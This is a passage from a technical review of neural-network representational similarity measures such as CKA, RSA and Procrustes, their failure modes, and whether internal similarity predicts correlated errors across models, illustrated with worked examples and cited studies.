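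Davari and colleagues also trained networks to match chosen maps of CKA scores between layers while keeping their outputs close to the original network's. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version trained to make all its layers look alike reached 85.5%, and a version trained to make them all look different reached 85.4%. Other versions had CKA maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of these networks, they found that training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class away from all the others, although the training objective didn't include this.

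Similar accuracy does not prove that these networks made the same mistakes, although training on the original network's outputs makes large differences unlikely. The networks are artificial, but ordinary training produces related effects. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images explained the high CKA scores between later layers of very large networks.

Duplicating a feature within a network can also change its CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function, and that duplicated features are enough to cause this. Suppose one model has nine neurons that each encode whether an image shows a dog or a car, and one that encodes whether it shows day or night. Another model has one dog-or-car neuron and nine day-or-night neurons. Both hold the same information, and suitable readouts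 could give them identical outputs. Their linear CKA is 2 × 9 / (9² + 1) = 0.22, and with 100 copies instead of nine it would be 0.02.

### High scores without the relevant information

The emphasis on high-variance patterns also causes the opposite error. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how high a score could go without the information that matters. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains. In one task, the monkeys saw coloured moving dots and had to attend to either colour or motion. As the score rose, Cloos and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier could identify from the artificial data which one the monkey was attending to.

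In one of the five sets of recordings, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1, but the classifier still did worse on them than on the real recordings. What counted as a good score also varied with the measure and the recordings. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the artificial data held about 90% of the task information. For one set of recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For a version of the Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 on one set of recordings and above 0.8 on another.

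They explain this by working out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one of a representation's main directions. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and the noise replaces direction k, then

CKA ≈ Σ λᵢ² / Σ λᵢ², with direction k left out of the top sum

Model Y from the previous section has 90% of its variance in the dog-or-car direction and 10% in the day-or-night direction. Suppose model Z is the same as Y, except that noise of equal variance replaces the day-or-night neuron, so Z can't distinguish day from night at all. With a large probe set, the linear CKA between Y and Z is 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.99. The linear CKA between X and Y was only 0.78, even though both distinguish day from night perfectly.

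The Procrustes distance gives weaker directions more weight. Between Y and Z it is √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45, so it shows the loss more clearly. But the distance between X and Y was 0.46, even though neither of those models had lost anything. Cloos and colleagues found that, for the recordings they examined, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

Their artificial data did not come from trained networks, and two real networks might rarely match so well in their main directions while one lacks a smaller direction that matters. But Ding and colleagues found a similar insensitivity when they removed low-variance directions from trained networks.

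### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, trained or not. So two networks can have similar tables of inner products just because they received the same photographs.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this with ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, then compared their first layers on 20 images. Linear CKA was 0.99 for the two random networks, but 0.95 for the trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. With so few images and the uncorrected formula, the large diagonals probably contributed to both scores.

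Cui and colleagues remove the effect of the inputs by regression. They compute a table K⁰ of similarities between the raw inputs, find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits each model's table K, and subtract it:

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in tables A and B. After a small adjustment that makes dK a valid table of inner products, CKA is computed from the two corrected tables. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

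In a larger test, the researchers compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and checked whether the similarity scores were clearly higher than those between random networks. At the fourth of ResNet-18's eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA scores were clearly higher for all 50 pairs. With uncorrected CKA, this was true of either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, it was true of almost no pairs with either version. This might be because networks trained on different tasks really diverge in later layers, which are also closest to the readout.

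It is less clear whether to remove the inputs' effect when studying shared failures. If two models both represent a photo of a wolf as similar to photos of huskies because the pixels are similar, both might call it a husky. The regression would subtract some of the similarity behind that shared mistake. Cui and colleagues had a different aim, which was a score that describes the networks independently of the dataset. Comparing against random networks, without subtracting anything, at least shows how much of a score the inputs could produce without learning.

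### What the probe set contains

Even with a large probe set and a corrected estimator, the score depends on the kind of inputs. CKA combines agreement about categories, such as dogs and cars, with agreement about individual images within a category. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in both tracks of the Re-Align Challenge at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, separates the two. When the probe set covers many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, and any two competent classifiers will do well on that part.

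For example, models Y and Z match on dogs and cars but not at all on day and night, and their linear CKA on a mixed set of photographs is 0.99. If the probe set contains only dogs, the dog-or-car neuron has the same value for every photograph, so centring removes it. The only neuron left is the day-or-night neuron, which is noise in Z, so linear CKA falls to about zero even though neither model has changed.

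The challenge entry reports the same pattern in real image models. With many categories, the models with the highest CKA scores were those with the lowest capacity. It attributes this to small models having no room for representations of their own and relying on the structure that the task requires. When the probe set contained only dog breeds, models with different architectures (the overall designs of their layers) diverged.

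A CKA score from a broad probe set mostly reflects distinctions that both models get right, such as dog versus car. It depends little on finer distinctions, such as those between terrier breeds, where good classifiers are more likely to make mistakes. This probably greatly limits how well the score predicts shared failures.

### Irrelevant activity

Two models that share a solution can also look different because one has extra activity that is irrelevant to the task. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to make networks solve the same task in different ways. They trained a reference network, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for being similar to the first. The second network could avoid many such penalties without finding a new solution, by copying the reference solution in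 a few directions of its activity and filling the rest with large, irrelevant activity.

Linear CKA can give a low score to two networks that share a solution. Suppose both networks hold the same k-dimensional pattern over P inputs, and the second adds strong random noise in many other directions. The noise gives the second network's table of inner products large, nearly equal values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. The cosine between this table and the first network's is at most about √(k/P). With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the two networks would score no more than about 0.1, although the second contains an exact copy of the first one's solution. Debiasing wouldn't help, because removing the diagonal would leave the tables with even less in common.

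RSA has the same weakness, and so does linear predictivity if it measures how well the reference network's activity predicts the second network's by linear regression. Qian and Pehlevan reversed the direction and penalised the second network when its activity could predict the reference network's. Extra noise doesn't hide the copied solution from this test, because the regression can ignore the noise. Qian and Pehlevan point out that CCA also avoids the problem, because it doesn't weight patterns by their size. The same property makes CCA useless when neurons outnumber inputs.

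The networks trained with the reversed penalty found solutions that worked differently. But when two models are trained to have a low CKA, one of them might simply add noise. Anyone who cites the low score as evidence of diversity has to rule that out.

### How far the measures disagree

Each measure fails in its own way, and the measures can also disagree about ordinary trained models. Cloos and colleagues compared several small networks with two sets of brain recordings, and the measures disagreed about which networks were most similar to the recordings. They also disagreed about whether the networks did better or worse than two baselines made by modifying the recordings.

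Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 35 image models, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each similarity measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the difference by the typical spread of the scores. The result, called d′, is higher when the measure separates the families more cleanly.

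| Measure | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |
| All seven combined by network fusion | 12.42 |

Among the measures that map one model's neurons onto another's, those that allowed more flexible mappings separated models less well. RSA, linear CKA and soft matching largely agreed about which pairs of models were similar. PWCCA and SVCCA agreed with each other but much less with the rest.

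The combined score in the last row uses a method from genomics. It turns each measure's scores into a network with stronger links between more similar models, then repeatedly updates each network using the others, so that links supported by several measures survive. Averaging the scores worked less well. The combined score also put all the models trained without labels in one group, whatever their architecture, whereas RSA roughly separated convolutional networks from Transformers.

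The high d′ of the combined score may partly reflect the method, which strengthens links between models that share neighbours and would sharpen groups in any case. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also found that stricter measures separate families better, but it acknowledges that this test relies on a human intuition that models from one family should cluster together, when models from different families may really have converged. Neither work tests whether models from the same family make the same mistakes, so a measure that recognises a model's architecture very well could still be useless for predicting its errors.

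### What a reported score should state

A similarity score is hard to interpret, and nearly impossible to compare with another, unless the person reporting it gives the following:

- The number of inputs and what they were. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. A score from dog breeds and a score from a thousand categories answer different questions.
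- The number of features in each representation, since this and the number of inputs determine how far uncorrected CKA is inflated.
- The layer in each model. In Cui and colleagues' test, the same pairs of networks stood out from random ones at the fourth block and not at the fifth.
- The exact estimator, including whether it is debiased. Cloos and colleagues collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages and found at least 12 variants of CKA alone.
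- A baseline, such as the score after shuffling the inputs or the score between untrained networks. A CKA of 0.8 means little if unrelated layers of the same size would also get 0.8.

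## What it means for two models to fail together

Testing whether internal similarity predicts shared failures requires a way to measure shared failure. Saying that two models "fail alike" can mean that they have the same accuracy, give the same answers, get the same inputs wrong, or give the same wrong answers. A pair can match closely on one of these and hardly at all on another.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 of the questions, and on 24 of those they pick the same wrong option.

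| Comparison | Result in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy | 90% for both | Which questions each model gets wrong |
| Same answers | 864 of 1,000 | Whether the matching answers are right |
| Errors on the same inputs | 40 of 1,000 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Same wrong answer | 24 of the 40 | How often the models fail together |

Which count matters depends on how the second model is used. If it takes over whenever the first model fails, all 40 joint failures matter, whether or not the wrong answers match. If a person compares the two models' answers and looks into every disagreement, only the 24 matching wrong answers go unnoticed. Either way, a score of internal similarity is useful only if it predicts overlap beyond the 10 or so joint failures expected if the models failed independently, because that baseline can be calculated from their accuracy,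 which is much easier to measure.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to find out whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. It takes three steps:

1. Count the questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. In the example they are both right on 840 and both wrong on 40, so the observed agreement is 0.88.
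2. Work out how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree in this sense: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
3. Divide the excess agreement by the largest excess possible: κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

The result is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between human raters. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same inputs. In the example, it would be −0.11 if the two models had no failures in common. An appendix to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − chance agreement), where the covariance is between the two models' records of right and wrong answers. The covariance in the example is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which gives 0.33 again.

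When two models have the same error rate e, the chance that one fails on an input where the other has failed is e + κ(1 − e). In the example this is 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4, or 40 of the first model's 100 failures. If both models were wrong only 1% of the time and κ were still 0.33, the second model would fail on about a third of the first model's failures. Joint failures would be 34 times as common as independence predicts, compared with four times in the example. The ratio of joint failures to the number expected under independence therefore grows as models improve, even if the second model is still right on about the same share of the first model's failures.

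Raw agreement is much less informative for accurate models. Two independent models that are each 99% accurate are both right or both wrong on 98% of questions, because both are nearly always right. Two models that are each 60% accurate on 1,000 questions and share 300 of their 400 errors agree on only 80%. The independent pair has higher raw agreement, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0, while the other pair's is 0.58.

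Kappa can understate shared failures when two models differ in accuracy. If one model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and its backup is wrong on 300, including the same 100, the backup fails every time it is needed, yet the pair's kappa is only 0.41. Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If two 99%-accurate models each make 10 errors on 1,000 questions, one more shared failure raises their kappa by 0.1. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) put confidence intervals around published scores and found that the intervals for individual models overlapped, so the data could not show which models were more consistent with people.

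Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The test pictures included line drawings, silhouettes and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three kinds, errors were more consistent between pairs of networks than between pairs of people. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design family and depth. Networks from the same family were more consistent on average, but this difference was small compared with the overall level of consistency. Because the networks shared both training data and convolutional design, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

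Geirhos and colleagues say that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. For example, two sorting algorithms can always give the same output by different steps. They assume that systems with the same strategy make consistent errors, which is close to claim A, that models which are alike inside fail together. They did not test this assumption on activations. They also leave open why copies of one network often differ substantially inside, while networks of quite different design make similar errors.

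### Agreement when both models err

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. For each pair of language models, Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models got wrong and calculated how often the wrong answers matched. In the example, they matched on 24 of 40 questions, a rate of 0.60.

They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| | HELM (Stanford) | Hugging Face leaderboard |
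|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042, four options each | 12,032, mostly ten options |
| Average agreement when both err | 0.60 | 0.423 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

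Kim and colleagues used regression to see which features of a pair were associated with higher agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 0.07 and a shared base architecture about 0.08. On HELM, a shared developer added only 0.02, and architecture data was incomplete because many of the models are proprietary. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. For two models from different companies, predicted agreement is 0.60 if both have average accuracy and about 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above average. So choosing two strong models from different companies does not avoid high agreement, at least on these tests.

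These numbers do not measure how often models fail together. If the two models in the example had only 10 joint failures, as independence predicts, and picked the same wrong option on 6 of them, the measure would still be 0.60. Its random baseline is also too low if some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option on a four-option question attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two independent models that both err would then pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and may appeal more to accurate models. Tieman and Markou use a measure of matching wrong answers that corrects for chance.

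Agreement between models can cause harm even when there is no clear right answer. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these shared rejections were necessarily errors, since some of the applicants may have been poor fits for the job.

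### Adding the models' probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each option, and its answer is usually the option with the highest one. If one model puts 51% on the first of two options and another puts 49% on it, their answers differ although the models are nearly identical. Goel and colleagues wanted a measure that used these probabilities and also distinguished between different wrong answers. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) keeps the form of kappa but changes both ingredients:

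observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o

chance = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models assign to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option. The observed part is the probability that the two answers would match if each model sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The chance part assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

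If both models in the example put all their probability on the option they choose, their observed agreement is 0.864 and their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, so CAPA is 0.27. CAPA would be 0.36 if the models gave the same wrong answer on all 40 shared errors and 0.14 if they did so on none. Error consistency would be 0.33 in all three cases.

CAPA also falls when models spread their probability across several options. Two identical models that always split their probability evenly between two options would get a CAPA of 0, the value for independent models. A low score therefore doesn't mean that two models differ, and CAPA scores can't be compared directly with error consistency scores.

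Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two sets of questions, MMLU-Pro (academic questions in 14 subjects) and Big-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's similarity to the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most Big-Bench Hard tasks. It also held when they ignored the models' probabilities, so greater confidence in stronger models can't be the whole explanation. A different measure, which compares only the shapes of the probability distributions, showed no clear trend. The CAPA trend was steeper for models further trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that step.

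Both leaderboard analyses cover models from early 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models released since.

To test architecture, Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 Mamba, which doesn't use the Transformer design, with Transformers of similar size and accuracy.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 Transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
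| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to make models diverse, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. The base models support this, since the two Falcon models are more similar to each other than either is to Llama. But Falcon3 Mamba's similarity to Llama is less than half that of the Falcon3 Transformer, so architecture seems to have made some difference. The comparison includes only one Mamba model of each kind, which is too few to determine how much.

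In the same study, nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves by this measure, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

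### Correlated forecasts

Some tasks have no fixed set of answers to match. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked for the probability of "yes". The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77.

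Spiro calculates from this that three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The standard formula for averaging k errors with equal pairwise correlation r, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives about 1.2. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not correct this.

The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, so the models may have seen some outcomes in training. He flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct on them. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78. He used one prompt, but other prompts gave similar patterns on a subset.

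A more serious difficulty is that the forecasters' errors on a question all include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that are independent of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the questions resolve "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Two unrelated forecasters can therefore exceed the 0.77 that Spiro found. That correlation does show that averaging the three models would remove little of their error, but not that they share biases, because part of it comes from events that no forecaster could have predicted with confidence.

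### Questions that are hard for every model

Uneven difficulty causes a similar problem in tests with fixed answers, because it makes even unrelated models fail together. If neither model ever fails on 750 of the 1,000 questions and each independently has a 40% chance of failing on each of the other 250, each will be wrong on about 100 questions and both on about 250 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 40. Kappa is then 0.33, as before.

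Real tests contain questions that are easy or hard for every model. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), six models answered questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six were right on 44.86% of the questions and all six were wrong on 8.19%. If the models were independent and the questions were equally difficult, six models that were all right on 44.86% of questions would all be wrong on at most about four in a million.

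*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52 between every pair of models' records of right and wrong answers. It took this as support for using other models' accuracy on a question as a rough measure of its difficulty. Someone studying correlated failure could use the same numbers to argue that the models share weaknesses.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the apparent correlation between language models comes from difficulty. Garg was also one of the researchers on the Kim paper. They used item response theory, a method from psychological testing, which models the chance that model j gets item i right as

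P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The study treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for tempting wrong options. After fitting the formula, the study subtracted its predictions from the actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

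When all items were assigned the same difficulty, the remaining correlations on HELM and Hugging Face were strongly positive, as they were with the baselines of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

A low correlation after adjusting for question difficulty does not prove that models fail independently, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions will be rated as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which they expected to be highly correlated, the remaining correlations were close to noise. These correlations grew as the researchers added models from other developers. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of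 model, trained to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of shared failures as independent failures on questions of varying difficulty. Whether correlation is "excess" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of baseline and models.

Difficulty may also be partly specific to language models. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models' scores on 58 word puzzles correlated with one another at 0.457 on average, while each model's correlation with human difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is for whole puzzles and the others are for individual words. But if a question is hard for models because the same information is missing from all their training data, treating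 it as just "hard" hides a correlated failure that a claim that the models are diverse should rule out.

Goel and colleagues had also examined difficulty and concluded that it was not a significant confounder. They sorted questions by how many models got them right and found about the same average similarity at each level, with a slight rise for the hardest. They wanted to know whether difficulty explained why similarity rises with capability, whereas Jo and colleagues asked how much correlation remains once the baseline includes difficulty. The two results are compatible because difficulty could account for much of the overall level of shared errors without explaining the rise in similarity with capability.

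For someone who relies on a backup model, the cause of the overlap makes little difference, because both models fail on the same 40 questions. The cause matters more when testing whether an internal similarity score predicts shared failures. A low score does not rule them out, because hard questions cause shared failures in every pair of models. The score could still help identify which pairs share more failures than others, but a researcher has to account for question difficulty and model accuracy before concluding that it does.

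## Why similar internals need not mean similar behaviour

A model's answer depends on both its representation and the readout that converts it into an answer. A score of internal similarity covers only the representation, so it can predict shared failures only if the representation largely determines the answer, which in general it doesn't.

### The same features, different answers

Model X from the earlier example has two neurons. One encodes whether a photograph shows a dog or a car (x₁), and the other whether it shows day or night (x₂). Suppose two models have exactly these neurons but different readouts. The "subject model" outputs yes when x₁ is positive, and the "light model" outputs yes when x₂ is positive. The correct output is yes for any photograph that shows a dog, daylight, or both.

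| Photograph | Correct answer | Subject model | Light model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by day | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog by night | yes | yes | no |
| Car by day | yes | no | yes |
| Car by night | no | no | no |

The two models' representations are identical, so linear CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But the models give the same answer on only two of the four photographs. Each is wrong once, on a different photograph, so they never fail together and their error consistency is −0.33. The representations contain enough information to avoid both mistakes, since a readout that outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive gets all four photographs right.

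Four photographs can be labelled yes or no in 16 ways, and a linear readout with a threshold can produce 14 of them from these two neurons. Identical internals therefore rule out only two of the 16 possible sets of answers.

The example assumes that the two readouts were produced in different ways. With the usual penalty on large weights, fitting a linear readout to a fixed representation has a single best solution, so two models with the same representation and the same training labels would end up with the same readout and make the same mistakes. Readouts are more likely to differ when developers adapt one base model to different purposes, or when the similarity score is measured at a middle layer with many more layers after it.

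Networks trained on the same labels can still behave differently on unusual inputs. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and another 20 with an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Similarity measured by CKA was 0.976 both between specialised and ordinary networks and among the ordinary ones, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score showed a significant difference. On heavily blurred digits, though, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%. This gap is small and concerns accuracy rather than which digits each network got wrong, but it shows that a similarity score computed on clean digits can miss a difference that appears on blurred ones.

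### Different features, the same answers

The subject model could also have a third neuron with activations 3z, where z = (1, −1, −1, 1). This neuron is positive for the dog by day and the car by night, and negative for the other two photographs. If the readout gives it a weight of zero, every answer stays the same.

The similarity scores change a lot. The shared neurons contribute 4² + 4² = 32 to the numerator of linear CKA, and the sizes of the two models' tables are √32 and √(4² + 4² + 36²) = √1328, so linear CKA is 32 / √(32 × 1328) ≈ 0.16.

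RSA falls even further. In the original model, the squared distance is 4 between photographs that differ in one respect and 8 between photographs that differ in both. The third neuron adds 36 to the first distance and nothing to the second, making them 40 and 8. The pairs that were closer together are now the ones farther apart, so the correlation between the two models' distances is −1, the lowest possible value.

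The second model fails on every input where the first one fails, even though these scores make the two models look very different. This counts against claim B, that models which differ inside fail independently. Davari and colleagues deliberately produced low CKA scores in real networks while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. It remains to be shown whether anything in ordinary training prevents this.

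### What the task fixes in a linear network

Braun and colleagues answered this question for two-layer linear networks, where the mathematics can be solved exactly. Such a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a readout matrix W₂ to get the output:

output = W₂W₁x

The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. Since the readout can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer, many different representations give the same product.

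Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error. The formulas hold for any training data and any learning method, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They then looked at four classes of solution. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
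|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Depend on the particular weights |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Depend on the particular weights |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

In the first two classes, the hidden layer can carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out, as with the 3z neuron. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, with weights that still perfectly solved the task of linking the items to their places in a hierarchy.

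In the last two classes, the representation can change only by rotation or reflection, which CKA and RSA ignore, so two networks from the same class that solve the same task will get a perfect score. Networks from different classes may score lower, because the minimum-weight solution also reflects the statistics of the inputs. The two classes are the same when the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

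Whether an internal score says anything about function therefore depends on what pushes a network into one of the last two classes. Braun and colleagues considered three candidates:

- **Good performance on new data.** The error on new inputs also depends only on the product W₂W₁. Many different representations can produce the best product, so good generalisation does not restrict the representation.
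- **Robustness to noise in the inputs.** The noise passes through the same product, and on average adds an error proportional to the size of W₂W₁. This favours the least-squares class, where the representation is still free.
- **Robustness to noise in the weights.** Noise in W₁ and W₂ affects the two layers separately, so the way the network divides the work between them matters. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to the size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂. This is exactly what the minimum-representation-norm class minimises.

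The 3z neuron shows why noise in the weights is different. Suppose each readout weight gets an independent random error with variance σ². The original subject model has activations of ±1 on two neurons, so its output gets noise with variance (1 + 1)σ² = 2σ². The third neuron should have no influence on the output, but the error in its readout weight gives it a small random one, which raises the variance to (1 + 1 + 9)σ² = 11σ². A network that had to tolerate such errors would do better without that neuron.

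Braun and colleagues also simulated networks whose weights drifted at random among the solutions to a task while their outputs stayed the same. The RSA score between two networks fluctuated unpredictably if either came from a class with a free representation, whether or not the two computed the same function. It stayed constant only when both came from the two restricted classes. A related method, which uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, gave slightly higher scores to networks with the same function, but the class of solution affected the scores more.

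### Nonlinear networks

Real networks are nonlinear, so the exact analysis doesn't cover them. To test whether they have the same freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs) on MNIST. A ReLU outputs zero below a threshold and rises in proportion to its input above it. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 digits together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

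This network might still label new images differently. Braun and colleagues therefore also made changes that preserve the output for every possible input, such as adding neurons that the readout ignores, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes alone made the similarities between inputs unrelated to the digits' classes. In tests on eight networks, noise in the weights damaged the altered versions more than the originals, as the linear theory predicts. Noise in the inputs damaged only the versions whose responses to input patterns absent from training had been altered.

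Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved more general results for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a broad class of weight changes that leave a network's function intact all affect the representation by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The wider the network, the wider the range of RSA scores it can have against a fixed reference without changing its function. For ReLU networks, this range eventually reaches limits as width increases, and those limits do not depend on the function.

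A wide enough network can usually have a correlation as close as desired to 1 or −1 with any reference, provided the probe set has no more inputs than each input has values, such as pixels. For P probe inputs, the theorem guarantees this once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than its function requires, which is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000. The extreme result therefore has little bearing on a layer of normal width and a large probe set, although smaller distortions need far fewer neurons.

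Theiss and colleagues also found differences that arose without any manipulation. They trained two-neuron networks on XOR, the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights led to six solutions in two families. Similarities between input representations in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. The families computed different functions that agreed on the task's four inputs.

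As in the linear case, the freedom to vary representations without changing the output disappears under some conditions if the weights are also kept as small as possible. Each feature then affects the similarities between inputs in proportion to its contribution to the output. Standard training tends to favour small weights, and developers often add a penalty on large ones, so real networks may be closer to this case than the constructed examples are. Braun and colleagues call this preference for small weights an inductive bias, a tendency of the training method, and argue against assuming that function and representation match without a specific reason.

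### Why hard tasks might force networks to align

In these examples, representations vary because networks have spare capacity. Representations should vary much less in networks without it, and *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of this. The paper builds on a 2024 proposal by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, one of the paper's two authors, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar.

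In the theory, two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one network's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match one to one, apart from rescaling. The main theorem is that if two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then the neurons that the task uses in the earlier layer are strongly aligned.

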